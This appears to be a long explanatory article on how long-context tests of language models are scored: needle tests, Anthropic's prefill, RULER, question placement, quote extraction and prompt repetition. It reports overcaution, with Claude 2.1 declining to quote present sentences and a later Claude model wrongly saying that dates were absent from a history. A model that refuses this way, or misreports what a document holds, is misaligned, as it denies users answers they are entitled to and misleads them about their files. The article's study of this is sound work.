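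Anthropic later published a score of 94.5% for Claude 2.1, but this too measures the model only when the prompt steers it into answering. *Model Card Claude 3* describes a broader test, with 30 different needles and a second haystack of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. Anthropic added "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:" to every prompt because this "improves recall by reducing refusals", and it reported no scores without the phrase.

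### An unnatural test or a real defect?

One view is that the 27% was an artefact of the test. A remark about sandwiches in an essay on start-ups is more likely to be a pasting mistake or a joke than something the author wanted to say. Durner suggested that ignoring irrelevant noise could be a useful feature. The same caution probably helped to reduce wrong answers about documents, and wrong answers matter to far more users than stray sentences do. When Anthropic asked about a detail that Graham had written himself, Claude 2.1 did much better without any addition to the prompt.

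The case for a real defect starts with the launch post, where Anthropic recommended the model for legal documents, financial reports and technical specifications. In such files, a sentence that seems out of place can matter most. A lease might have forty pages on rent and repairs and one line that lets the landlord end it early. Someone who asks a model about a file that long probably hasn't read all of it, and so can't tell that the model has left something out.

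Claude 2.1's replies made this worse, because a user would naturally take "no definitive answer" as a fact about the document. Suppose that half of all questions about odd details have an answer in the file, that the model always declines when there is none, and that it declines 73% of the time when there is one. Then

0.73 / (0.73 + 1) ≈ 42%

of its "no answer" replies would be wrong.

A model can be cautious without hiding the sentence. In one test, Claude 3 Opus quoted a needle about the best pizza toppings, then added that the sentence seemed out of place and that someone might have inserted it as a joke or a test. This reply gives the user both the line and a reason to doubt it. (It also began with Anthropic's added phrase, so it doesn't show what Opus would have done with a plain question.)

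Later evidence suggests that the problem extended beyond strange needles. *Context Rot* (2025), from Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. In one test, the models were asked 306 questions about a user's past conversations with a chatbot, and were given either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Claude models' scores dropped the most with the whole history, largely because they declined to answer. For example, when asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although the history included them.

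Those are different models from Claude 2.1, so this is only indirect evidence about the 2023 test. But the tomato question is an ordinary one, and nobody had planted an absurd sentence in the text. The defect seems real, though the 27% score probably makes it look more common than it was for ordinary users of Claude 2.1. That score is still a better guide than 98% to how the model would handle a plain question about an odd line in a long file.

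### What the prefill costs when there is no answer

When a document contains nothing relevant, the prefill may lead the model to quote a useless sentence or make one up. A reader of *Interesting Research Out of Anthropic on Long Context Prompting* warned at the time that priming a reply can lead to hallucinations. Anthropic had defined a hallucination as the model stating that something is present when it isn't, such as when it summarizes a document the user never supplied.

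The needle test can't measure false answers because every document contains a needle, so a model that always quotes something can only raise its score. An evaluator would also need documents without a needle.

The table shows possible results of such a test on 100 documents that contain the answer and 100 that don't. The 27 and the 98 come from Anthropic's test, and the false-answer figures are invented.

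| | Plain prompt | With the prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Answer present: model gives it | 27 | 98 |
| Answer present: model declines | 73 | 2 |
| Answer absent: model declines | 98 | 60 |
| Answer absent: model gives a false answer | 2 | 40 |
| Recall (the needle-test score) | 27% | 98% |
| Share of the model's answers that are right | 93% | 71% |

In this example, the prefill more than triples recall and raises the number of correct outcomes from 125 to 158 out of 200. But the user can trust the answers it gives less, because 98 of 138 are right, compared with 27 of 29 without the prefill.

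The loss grows when answers are rare. If a lawyer searched 1,000 contracts for a clause that only 100 of them contain, the plain prompt would, at the same rates, find 27 of the clauses and give 18 false answers. The prefill would find 98 and give 360 false answers, so only about one answer in five would be right. The lawyer would have to check nearly five extra false answers for each extra clause found. The extra checking may well be worth it, since checking a quotation can be as simple as searching the contract for it, and missing a clause could be expensive. The prefill would be a bad choice for a program that acted on each answer without checking.

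How often a real prefill causes false answers probably depends on its wording and on the document. The model can truthfully complete "the most relevant sentence" with one that doesn't answer the question, because that sentence only has to be more relevant than the others. The risk of a false answer is greater when the text contains a sentence that almost fits the question. One of Chroma's questions asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the researchers added similar sentences, such as one about a college professor's advice. GPT models often answered confidently from the wrong sentence, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say that they could find no answer. A prefill that made the Claude models answer anyway might lead them to make some of the GPT models' errors.

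### Later tests built in the fix

Test designers soon made an opening like Anthropic's part of the standard procedure. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds an answer prefix to each of its 13 long-text tasks to stop models from refusing or explaining. In the simplest task, the needle assigns a "special magic number" to some word. The model is asked for the number, and the prefix restates the question as an unfinished statement ending in "is". A program then checks whether the reply contains the right number.

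For most models, Hsieh and colleagues placed the prefix at the start of the model's reply. With GPT-4, they put it at the end of the prompt and added an instruction to answer directly. The prefix makes comparisons between models fairer in one respect, because a cautious model doesn't lose points for declining to answer. But a high RULER score is therefore no evidence that the model will answer a question asked without the prefix. The magic-number prefix restricts the reply even more than Anthropic's did, since only a number can sensibly follow it.

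The prefix also makes the model answer directly, without written working first. That hardly matters for copying out a number, but written working might help with some RULER tasks, such as tracing a chain of variables or finding the ten most common words in a long list.

In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the prefix for ordinary models but removed it for reasoning models, which in early trials had tended to reason first instead of completing the statement. They let the reasoning models write up to 8,192 tokens and then extracted the answer from the text after the reasoning.

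The change makes some of their comparisons harder to interpret. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to reason over long texts, and it scored 76.8% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 69.4% for the original. The trained model presumably ran without the prefix and the original ran with it, so some of the 7-point gain may come from the prompt. However, being able to reason did not guarantee a good score. At the same length, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 65.4%, well below the 89.1% of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

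Anthropic kept adjusting its prompts too. Its chart for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows near-perfect recall and includes a note that the test used "a modified prompt".

An evaluator can also count refusals separately instead of preventing them. Chroma did this in a test that asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it. Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the time, sometimes citing a risk of reproducing copyrighted text, and GPT-4.1 declined 2.55% of the time. Chroma excluded these refusals from the accuracy scores and reported them alongside. It dropped GPT-3.5 Turbo from the test because the model produced nothing in 60.29% of its runs. In a single score, those empty outputs would have looked like an inability to copy.

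### How little a simple retrieval score covers

Even a model that always finds the needle and always answers may do badly with long documents. The table compares RULER's version of the plain needle test with the average over all 13 tasks.

| Model | Plain needle test, 128,000 tokens (%) | All 13 tasks, 4,000 tokens (%) | All 13 tasks, 128,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
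| GLM4 9B | 100 | 94.7 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 96.6 | 81.2 |
| Yi 34B | 100 | 93.3 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 96.5 | 66.6 |
| LWM 7B | 100 | 82.3 | 65.0 |

All six models score practically the same on the needle test, but on the full set of tasks their scores at the longest length are up to 29 points apart. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 78.9% on the eight retrieval tasks, several of which add decoy needles or require finding more than one item. It scored 59.2% on tracing variables, 47.6% on answering questions from a pile of documents and 39.8% on finding common words. Most of these tasks were well within its ability when the text was short. At 4,000 tokens, it scored between 99.9% and 100% on everything except the document questions, where it scored 77.2%.

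RULER's tasks are artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues say they could not check how well its scores predict performance on realistic tasks. They also did only preliminary tests of other prompt wordings, so a better prompt might raise some of these scores.

Chroma made the needle test harder in a more natural way by writing needles that were less similar in meaning to the question. Models still found these needles in short texts, but as the text grew, their scores fell faster than with closely matching needles. Kamradt's needle and question both mention things to do in San Francisco, so they are unusually easy to match.

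Chroma also compared needles that blended into the text with needles that stood out. In Graham's essays, models did better with a sentence about search technology than with one about writing, which Graham often discusses. In a haystack of research papers, the difference was small. Chroma warns against generalizing from two subjects, but the result suggests that an out-of-place sentence is, if anything, easier to find. That supports Anthropic's view that Claude 2.1's trouble with such sentences came mainly from reluctance to answer.

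By 2026, researchers were testing whether models could reason over long texts as well as find things in them. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems with the relevant facts scattered through thousands of tokens of filler. To measure how much of each model's reasoning was copied, they counted the three-token runs that also appeared in the prompt. As the text grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the copied share rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied the least.

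Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64,000 tokens, Fang and colleagues used a stricter measure of copying that counted only runs of ten tokens. When copying was below 40% by this measure, the model got 55% to 64% of the problems right and wrote about 21,000 tokens of reasoning. Above that level, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, and the reasoning grew to more than 58,000 tokens. The copying may not have caused the errors, because a model may also copy more when it is already failing to solve a problem. But the pattern held among problems that needed the same number of steps, which makes it less likely that the difficulty of the problems explains both the copying and the errors.

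Correct answers also copied more from the relevant facts and less from the filler. Anthropic's prefill gets a model to copy one sentence, which is all the needle test requires, but in these problems the model has to pick out many facts, ignore similar ones and combine them. Fang and colleagues tried to train models to do this better by rewarding them for using the relevant text and penalizing them for copying the rest. This raised average scores on five other tests by up to 4.6 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

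### Which models still accept a prefill?

Current Claude models do not accept prefills, so developers can no longer use the 2023 edit on them in its original form. In mid-2025, Anthropic still recommended prefills in its documentation and told developers that a few sentences could "vastly improve" performance. A prefill now produces an error message that the conversation must end with a user message, as shown in a user's post in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a June 2026 thread on Google's developer forum. Anthropic now points developers to written instructions or to settings that enforce an output format.

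Anyone who runs an open-weight model, by contrast, controls all the text it receives, including the start of its reply. Hsieh and colleagues could therefore add their prefix to models such as Llama and Qwen, and the method still works on newer open models.

An evaluator can still use the user's message to ask a current Claude model for the most relevant sentence, but the model can reply that there isn't one. That could reduce false answers when the text contains no answer. It also means that a needle test on these models again measures the ability to find the sentence together with the willingness to give it, unless the evaluator counts refusals separately.

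## How much do question placement and quote extraction change long-document scores?

In published experiments, moving the question or repeating the prompt changed scores by 0 to 76 percentage points. The large gains came on artificial lookups, such as finding one random code among hundreds, when the model had to answer immediately. The same changes made little difference on questions about ordinary prose. Asking the model to copy out relevant quotes before answering helped in every comparison Anthropic ran, but on Claude 2, quotes and worked examples together added only 2.2 points.

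### Why order matters

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, representing that token in its context. This computation can use earlier tokens but not later ones.

If a prompt contains a 200-page report followed by the question "Who approved the loan?", the model processes the report without any information about the question. It therefore represents the sentence about the loan the same way it would for any other question. The model can still answer, because the question and the reply come after the report and can draw on all of it. But it has to pick out the right sentence from representations that weren't tailored to the question.

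If the question comes first, the model can use it while processing the report, and the sentence about the loan may already stand out. But the question is then 200 pages away from the reply, and the model's representation of the question contains nothing from the report. This argument alone doesn't show which order is better.

Putting the question at both ends should combine the advantages of each placement. Copying out quotes should have a similar effect. When the model copies the sentence about the loan into its reply, it processes that sentence again with the question in its context, and the copy sits right next to the answer.

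### Asking before and after the documents

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues tested putting the question at both the start and the end of the prompt on two tasks. The first used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. The model received 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search program chose the others because they looked relevant.

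When the question came at the end of the prompt, accuracy depended on the position of the answer passage. It was highest when that passage was at the start or end of the list and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored more than 20 points lower at its worst position than at its best. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst score was below the 56.1% it got with no passages. It scored 88.3% when given only the passage containing the answer.

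In the second task, the model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random 36-character codes instead of ordinary text. It was then given the first code of one pair and had to return the second. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6% when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list.

When Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the data, every model scored almost perfectly on the code-lookup task, and GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 100% with 300 pairs of codes. On the Wikipedia questions, scores rose slightly when the passage containing the answer came first and fell slightly when it came anywhere else.

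The results probably differ because only one pair matches the code exactly, so a model that already has the code can recognize that pair as soon as it appears. The Wikipedia passages all resembled the question, so having the question in advance would make many of them stand out, and the model still had to work out which one answered it.

Other results from the same study partly support the idea that reading direction matters. In encoder-decoder models, each input token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. The score of Flan-UL2, a Google model of this kind, varied by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the longest it had seen in training. On longer inputs, it scored lower when the relevant information was in the middle, even though it could still read in both directions.

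### Anthropic's test of quote extraction

Two months before releasing Claude 2.1, Anthropic tested two other prompt changes. *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) compared prompts with and without an instruction to pull out quotes, and with and without examples of correctly answered questions.

The researchers started from a government publication dated 13 July 2023, which was too recent for Claude to have seen in training. They split it into sections and had Claude write five multiple-choice questions about each, with one right answer and three wrong ones. Claude tended to make the right answer more detailed than the others, which gave it away, and it wrote questions about "this notice", which make no sense in a document with a dozen notices. The researchers added guidelines and two sample sections with hand-written questions to prevent such problems.

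Most of the tests used Claude Instant 1.2, a smaller and faster model than Claude 2. When given only the section each question came from, it answered about 90% of the questions correctly, and the questions it missed were discarded as too hard. It still got 34% right when given a random section that didn't contain the answer. Guessing would have produced about 25%, so some questions must have contained clues or drawn on general knowledge.

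For each question, the researchers then stitched random sections together into a long document, which they called a "randomized collage". (The post gives the lengths as roughly 75,000 and 90,000 tokens in one place and as 70,000 and 95,000 in another.) They tried four prompts:

| Prompt | Examples given with the question |
|---|---|
| Base | none |
| General examples | two fixed questions, on the first US president and the boiling point of water |
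| Two examples | two questions about other sections of the same document |
| Five examples | five questions about other sections of the same document |

They ran each of the four prompts with and without an instruction to copy relevant quotes into a scratchpad, a part of the reply set aside for working. They also put the answer at the beginning, middle or end of the document and used two document lengths, which makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations.

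Extracting quotes helped in every direct comparison. Examples about the same document also helped, and five helped more than two. General-knowledge examples did not seem to help, even though they were also multiple-choice questions, so the useful examples probably did more than show Claude the answer format.

Recall improved at the beginning and middle of the document but could fall at the end. Anthropic suggested this was because the examples pushed the end of the document further from the reply. Anthropic also said that quotes always helped. Presumably it meant on average across the three positions, or else the examples alone caused the losses.

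The researchers tested Claude 2 only with the base prompt and with the combination that had worked best for Claude Instant. Its score rose from 0.939 to 0.961, so its error rate fell from 6.1% to 3.9%:

(6.1 − 3.9) / 6.1 ≈ 0.36,

a 36% cut in errors. Lucky guesses don't affect this proportion. If Claude 2 guessed right on 34% of the questions whose answers it failed to find, the true share of misses was 6.1 / 0.66 ≈ 9.2% before and 3.9 / 0.66 ≈ 5.9% after, which is also a 36% cut.

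The result is weaker evidence for quoting than it looks, because the better prompt also included examples. The difference could also be partly due to chance. At these scores, a 2.2-point difference between two independent runs needs about 780 questions to reach two standard errors, and the post doesn't report how many the researchers used.

The prefill that raised Claude 2.1's needle score by 71 points also made the model quote before answering. In this test, though, the answers belonged naturally in the documents and the model chose from four options, so it had little reason to decline. The much smaller gain fits Anthropic's view that the prefill mainly overcame Claude 2.1's reluctance to answer. The comparison is rough because both the models and the tests differed.

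Anthropic's results also differed from the U-shaped curve. Claude Instant did steadily worse the further the answer was from the question, which came at the end, while Claude 2 showed only a small dip in the middle of the longer documents. Anthropic pointed out that a recent paper with a U-shaped result had used much shorter inputs, averaging 15,000 tokens.

### What developers recommend

Developers disagree about where the question should go. The main guides are Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2; Google's *Long context*; and OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* and more general *Prompt engineering*, the latter of which uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples.

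| Guide | Recommended order | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, current models | documents, then question, instructions and examples | better performance on all models |
| Google, Gemini | documents, then question | better performance in most cases, especially with long inputs |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | instructions before and after the documents; if only once, before | better performance in its tests |
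| OpenAI, general | instructions and examples, then documents | documents often change from one request to the next |

In June 2026, Anthropic still told developers that putting the question at the end of the prompt could improve response quality by "up to 30% in tests", especially with several complex documents. The figure dates from August 2024 or earlier, as Willison (2024) quoted the same sentence in *26th August 2024*. Anthropic also gave it in an earlier guide to the context window of the Claude 3 models. None of these pages explains which model Anthropic tested, how it measured quality, or whether 30% means percentage points. "Up to 30%" is the best case, so the typical gain could be much smaller.

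The advice for GPT-4.1 is closest to the experiment by Liu and colleagues, although the advice is about instructions rather than questions. One of OpenAI's sample prompts also puts the user's question above the documents and an instruction to think step by step below them. GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before it replies, so it may benefit more from having the question early. The companies may also have trained their models on different prompt layouts. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who uses one layout for every model may put some of them at a disadvantage. The guides don't give enough figures to estimate the size of that disadvantage.

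Some of the advice concerns cost rather than accuracy. A model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so a provider can store its work on the start of a prompt and reuse it for later prompts that start the same way, which is called prompt caching. Someone with 50 questions about one contract saves money by putting the contract first, while someone with one set of instructions for 50 contracts saves money by putting the instructions first. OpenAI recommends starting with the reusable text for this reason, but adds that the best order may vary by model.

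Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that a model can stop at the first relevant passage when the information is spread over several places. It recommends putting the question after the documents and opening it with "Based on the entire document above...", but it gives no scores with and without the phrase. It also recommends putting the most important restrictions on the last line, because the model may drop them if they come too early.

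Anthropic still recommends quote extraction for long documents. In its example, the model acts as a physician's assistant. It first finds quotes relevant to the symptoms in a patient's records and appointment history, then uses them to list information that would help the doctor diagnose the patient. The request for quotes goes in the user's message, so it works on the recent Claude models that reject prefills.

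Question placement and quote extraction have little room to improve current models' scores on simple retrieval. Google says Gemini is about 99% accurate when it has to find one piece of information, but less accurate when it has to find many at once. A developer who needed 99% accuracy on 100 facts would probably have to send 100 separate requests.

### Sending the whole prompt twice

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) at Google sent each prompt twice in a row, as one message. Every token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy, so the model processes the documents, answer options and question again with access to all of them.

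The researchers tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in February and March 2025, and told the models not to reason before answering. They used seven benchmarks and ran the three multiple-choice ones twice, once with the question before the options and once with the options first. That gave 10 tests per model and 70 comparisons in all.

Repeating the prompt won 47 of the 70 comparisons and lost none. Leviathan and colleagues counted a win when one prompt beat the other at a significance level of 0.1 on the McNemar test, which uses only the questions answered correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with the other. That threshold is fairly lenient, but if repetition had no effect, only about seven of the 70 comparisons would be significant, split between wins and losses. On the multiple-choice tests, gains were larger when the options came first, as the argument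 about reading order predicts.

The largest gain they quote was on NameIndex, a test that gives the model a list of 50 names followed by the question "What's the 25th name?" Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 21.33% with the ordinary prompt and 97.33% with the prompt sent twice. Nothing before the first list indicates that the names need to be counted. The question has already appeared by the time the model reaches the second list, so it can probably mark the 25th name when it gets there.

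That gain of 76 points is larger than the 61 points from "Let's think step by step" on MultiArith or the 71 from Claude 2.1's prefill. But Leviathan and colleagues say they designed NameIndex and a second test specifically to demonstrate that repetition is useful, and nobody had been using NameIndex to measure Flash-Lite's ability. In the second test, the model has to find the name between two others in a list of 40. All seven models gained strongly on both tests.

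Those two tests account for 14 of the 70 comparisons. Even if repetition won all 14, it must have won at least 33 of the other 56, which used standard benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH. The effect therefore also appears outside the tests built to show it, although gains were generally smaller there.

The prompt's extra length does not explain the result. When Leviathan and colleagues padded each prompt with full stops to the length of the doubled version and told the model to ignore them, scores did not improve. On the two custom tests, sending the prompt three times often did much better than sending it twice.

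The benefit of repeating the prompt almost disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. In 28 comparisons, repetition improved scores in 5, lowered them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues point out that written reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt. The model then already has a second copy of the important text after the question.

Repetition should therefore do little for the strongest current models, which reason by default. It may help on easy questions, because Anthropic says that several Claude models whose reasoning is always on answer directly when a question doesn't require reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2, however, reasons before almost every reply at its higher effort settings.

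Repeating the prompt doubles the input, so it cannot work when the document fills more than half the context window. Unlike quotes or written reasoning, it does not lengthen the reply. It usually added no delay either, because a model can process input tokens in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time, though the Claude models did take longer on very long requests. None of the standard benchmarks tested long documents, and Leviathan and colleagues leave open whether repeating only part of a long prompt would be enough.

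### Repeating only the question

A year earlier, *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) found no reliable benefit from repeating just the question. It tested five models on 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension sets, asking each question one, three or five times in the same prompt. The table averages the five models' scores.

| Prompt | HotpotQA (%) | SQuAD (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
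|---|---|---|---|
| Question once, no passage | 36.8 | 42.8 | 39.2 |
| Passage, then question once | 56.2 | 95.8 | 69.2 |
| Passage, then question five times | 55.8 | 94.8 | 70.0 |
| Question, passage, question | 56.0 | 94.2 | 69.0 |

Including the passage raised scores by 19 to 53 points, but no way of repeating the question raised them by as much as 1 point on average. The largest single gain from repetition was 6 points, for Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA without the passage. Shaier and colleagues found none of the differences statistically significant. With so many comparisons, a few gains of that size could easily arise by chance.

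Asking the question five times after the passage doesn't change how the model processes the passage, which still comes before the first mention of the question. The lack of a gain there is compatible with the results for whole prompts. The last row is harder to reconcile with those results, because there the question did come before the passage. But Liu and colleagues had found much the same with Wikipedia passages, and SQuAD left almost no room for improvement, since the models already answered about 96% of its questions correctly.

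*Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a more favourable result on reasoning problems, where giving a model the question twice consistently improved its reasoning, except in some tests on ChatGPT. Repeating the question in an arithmetic word problem repeats all the facts the model needs, whereas in a reading-comprehension test the facts are in the passage, which isn't repeated.

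## Why had evaluators not tried these phrases earlier?

In the arithmetic case, the standard test procedures gave models little or no room to write out reasoning, and evaluators who wanted better scores added examples instead of instructions. The phrase also had little effect on most of the models available to them. Cost was at most a minor reason. In the Claude 2.1 case, Anthropic published its fix only 15 days after releasing the model, so the main question is why the company had not found the problem before the release.

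The people involved gave some of these explanations themselves, and their published procedures show others. The rest are only inferred from dates and figures.

### Procedures that left no room for reasoning

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers ran multiple-choice tests in which the model wrote nothing. They supplied each possible answer as a continuation of the prompt and compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave them. GPT-3 wrote answers in the arithmetic tests, but the examples went straight from question to result, as in "Q: What is 6+(4*8)? A: 38".

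With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, but it solved only 21.3% of problems that required two operations on three one-digit numbers. This gap was a clue that the model might manage the second operation if it first wrote down the result of the first. The researchers took the 21.3% as a sign that GPT-3 had some ability beyond single operations, and they reported no test with written steps.

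DeepMind's tests of Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, left even less room for such phrases. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the researchers chose 152 tasks that required the model only to assign probabilities to given text. Twenty measured how well it predicted ordinary writing, and the rest were multiple-choice. Gopher beat its smaller versions on most tasks but gained less in mathematics and logic, and it did worse than a smaller model on high school mathematics. The researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs on some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning.

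That conclusion was fair for models that answer immediately. Kojima and colleagues later found that as models grew, their scores on word problems rose steeply if they wrote out their reasoning but stayed nearly flat if they didn't. None of DeepMind's 152 tasks could have shown this rise.

### How a program scores one MMLU question

MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, is an example of a procedure that excludes reasoning. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) includes a high school mathematics question about made-up units: if 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30.

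A person would convert the units in two stages:

42 baps = 14 × 3 baps = 14 × 5 yaps = 70 yaps

70 yaps = 10 × 7 yaps = 10 × 4 daps = 40 daps

The answer is therefore C. To test a model, the program builds a prompt from a line naming the subject, up to five solved questions, and then this question. Each solved question ends in "Answer:" and a letter, while the new question ends in "Answer:" alone. The model processes the prompt once and produces a probability for every possible next token. The table shows made-up examples of these probabilities.

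| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.18 |
| B | 0.15 |
| C | 0.24 |
| D | 0.13 |
| all others, such as "To" or "First" | 0.30 |

The program looks up only the four letters and takes the most probable one:

prediction = the letter *a* in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(*a* | prompt).

In this example the program records C, which GPT-3 also chose. The model had not written anything, so it had to do both conversions in a single pass through its layers. The program ignores the 30% of the probability that went to other tokens, some of which would have started a worked solution, and it would ignore them even if their share were 90%.

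If an evaluator inserts "Let's think step by step" before "Answer:", the model still has no chance to write any steps. If the phrase replaces "Answer:", the most likely next token is a word such as "First", and the probabilities of the four letters no longer mean much. To benefit from the phrase, the evaluator would have to change the program so that the model writes a solution before the program adds "Answer:" and compares the letters.

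Hendrycks and colleagues made MMLU multiple choice because free text is notoriously hard to mark. They also knew that college mathematics questions often require chains of reasoning. Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects emphasized mathematics or calculation, and the researchers suggested that it learned facts more readily than procedures. Five months later, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) suspected that GPT-3 did badly on MMLU partly because the format forced it to answer with its first token.

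Other evaluators reused this procedure. Biderman and colleagues maintain the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used library of benchmark programs from the research group EleutherAI. They try to match the method and prompts of the paper that introduced each benchmark. Many benchmarks are older than prompting, and for these they often follow the GPT-3 paper. The MMLU settings they published in 2024 still end the prompt in "Answer:" and accept only the four answer letters. The library can also let a model write freely, but anyone who ran MMLU with those settings tested the model without written reasoning.

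Comparing probabilities was a sensible method for the models of 2020. Biderman and colleagues point out that it can rank small models, or models not yet trained to follow instructions, that would not produce a readable answer on their own.

These procedures are documented to have excluded reasoning, but the claim that they delayed the discovery is an inference. They can't be the whole explanation, because models wrote their own answers on MultiArith and GSM8K.

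### Evaluators added examples instead

Evaluators usually put solved examples in the prompt on tests with written answers. Kojima and colleagues wrote that this practice, known as few-shot learning, "was taken as a given" for difficult tasks.

Evaluators had good evidence for putting examples in their prompts. In the GPT-3 paper, the model often scored less than half as high without examples as it did with many. GPT-3's context window had room for 10 to 100 examples, and where OpenAI's researchers had separate practice questions, they tried several numbers of examples and kept the best. On three benchmarks, they chose a different scoring formula because it gave better results on the practice questions. They tried to raise the scores mostly by changing the number of examples or the scoring, neither of which would have made GPT-3 write out its reasoning.

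Reynolds and McDonell argued that examples often don't teach a model anything and mainly show it which task to do. They tested this on French-to-English translation using BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. On Curie, the second-largest GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold, OpenAI's prompt scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. A plainer prompt, with only the names of the two languages, colons and the French sentence, scored 33.3 without examples. Adding one example lowered its score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story.

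The result was less clear on the smaller Babbage model, where OpenAI's prompt with ten examples still scored slightly higher, 25.1 against 23.5. Even so, the result showed that a low score without examples could come from a badly worded prompt, a year before anyone reported such an effect on word problems.

### Comparable scores need a fixed prompt

Evaluators also had a reason to leave prompts alone. If one model gets a better prompt than another, the difference between their scores no longer shows which model is better. Biderman and colleagues advise using the same prompts for every model and not optimizing them for any one model. They also tend to follow the developers' procedures, partly because outsiders can't rerun tests on unreleased models such as Google's PaLM and must copy the developer's method to compare models fairly.

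The norm is documented, at least for 2024, but its role in the arithmetic case is inferred. It doesn't rule out "Let's think step by step", because an evaluator could add the phrase for every model. But the new scores wouldn't be comparable with the published ones, so someone would have to retest the older models.

When researchers all use the same prompt, they can all draw the same wrong conclusion about a model. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B did no better than chance on ARC when it had to choose a letter. Biderman and colleagues write that if the GPT-3 paper had made that format the standard, they could plausibly have decided that their training data was "garbage" and spent a long time looking for a fault that wasn't there.

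The need for comparable scores is a weak explanation by itself, because developers also have a strong interest in high scores. Biderman and colleagues describe pressure to choose prompts that make a model look good. That pressure should have led someone at OpenAI or Google to try a few instructions.

### Several papers came close

By early 2022, four papers had shown models writing out steps before an answer, but each left something untested.

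| Date | Paper | What made the model write steps | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell | a phrase, with no examples | scores on a reasoning benchmark |
| October 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues | fine-tuning on written solutions | a model without that training |
| late 2021 | Nye and colleagues | fine-tuning or worked examples | a prompt without examples |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues | worked examples | a prompt without examples |

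A few early users had shared step-by-step dialogues with GPT-3 on blogs and social media, but Reynolds and McDonell came closest. They proposed the phrase "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", along with a second fragment, "Thus, the correct answer is", to get a final answer that a program could read. This is essentially the two-stage method Kojima and colleagues used 14 months later. When Kojima and colleagues tested Reynolds and McDonell's phrase on MultiArith, it scored 72.2%, more than 54 points above the baseline.

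Kojima and colleagues say that Reynolds and McDonell treated the phrase as specific to one task. This seems unfair, since Reynolds and McDonell called the phrase generic, tried it on a mathematics problem and a verbal analogy, and said such phrases should be tested on a range of tasks and models. But they published no scores for it.

Their printed examples would not have persuaded many readers either. The mathematics problem defined f(x) as x times x and asked for f(f(3)), which is 81. With the phrase added, GPT-3 wrote two lines of working and answered 27. On the analogy problem, it listed four sensible steps but didn't carry them out.

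A proper test in February 2021 would also have shown a much smaller gain. Reynolds and McDonell used the original GPT-3, on which "Let's think step by step" later added 16 points on MultiArith. Text-davinci-002, which gained 61 points, did not exist yet, because OpenAI trained it on data up to June 2021. Kojima and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2022, so at most about a year passed before they found the larger gain.

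Cobbe and colleagues asked the people who wrote GSM8K's problems to explain their work as fully as possible, and noted that a model should write its full solution before the answer. Their model was much less accurate without written solutions, which suggested that the steps mattered a great deal. But both versions of the model had learned their format through fine-tuning, so the comparison didn't show that an ordinary model would write useful steps if prompted. Cobbe and colleagues instead trained a second model to choose among many attempted solutions, which they estimated helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger.

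Nye and colleagues also came close to trying such a phrase. They suggested changing the task instead of the model, and their abstract describes asking models to work "step by step". But they showed models the exact format of the steps, either in examples or through fine-tuning. None of these researchers explained why they didn't try an instruction alone. They may have assumed that a model needed to see a worked solution, which would fit the general habit of using examples, but that is an inference.

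### A quick trial could have misled

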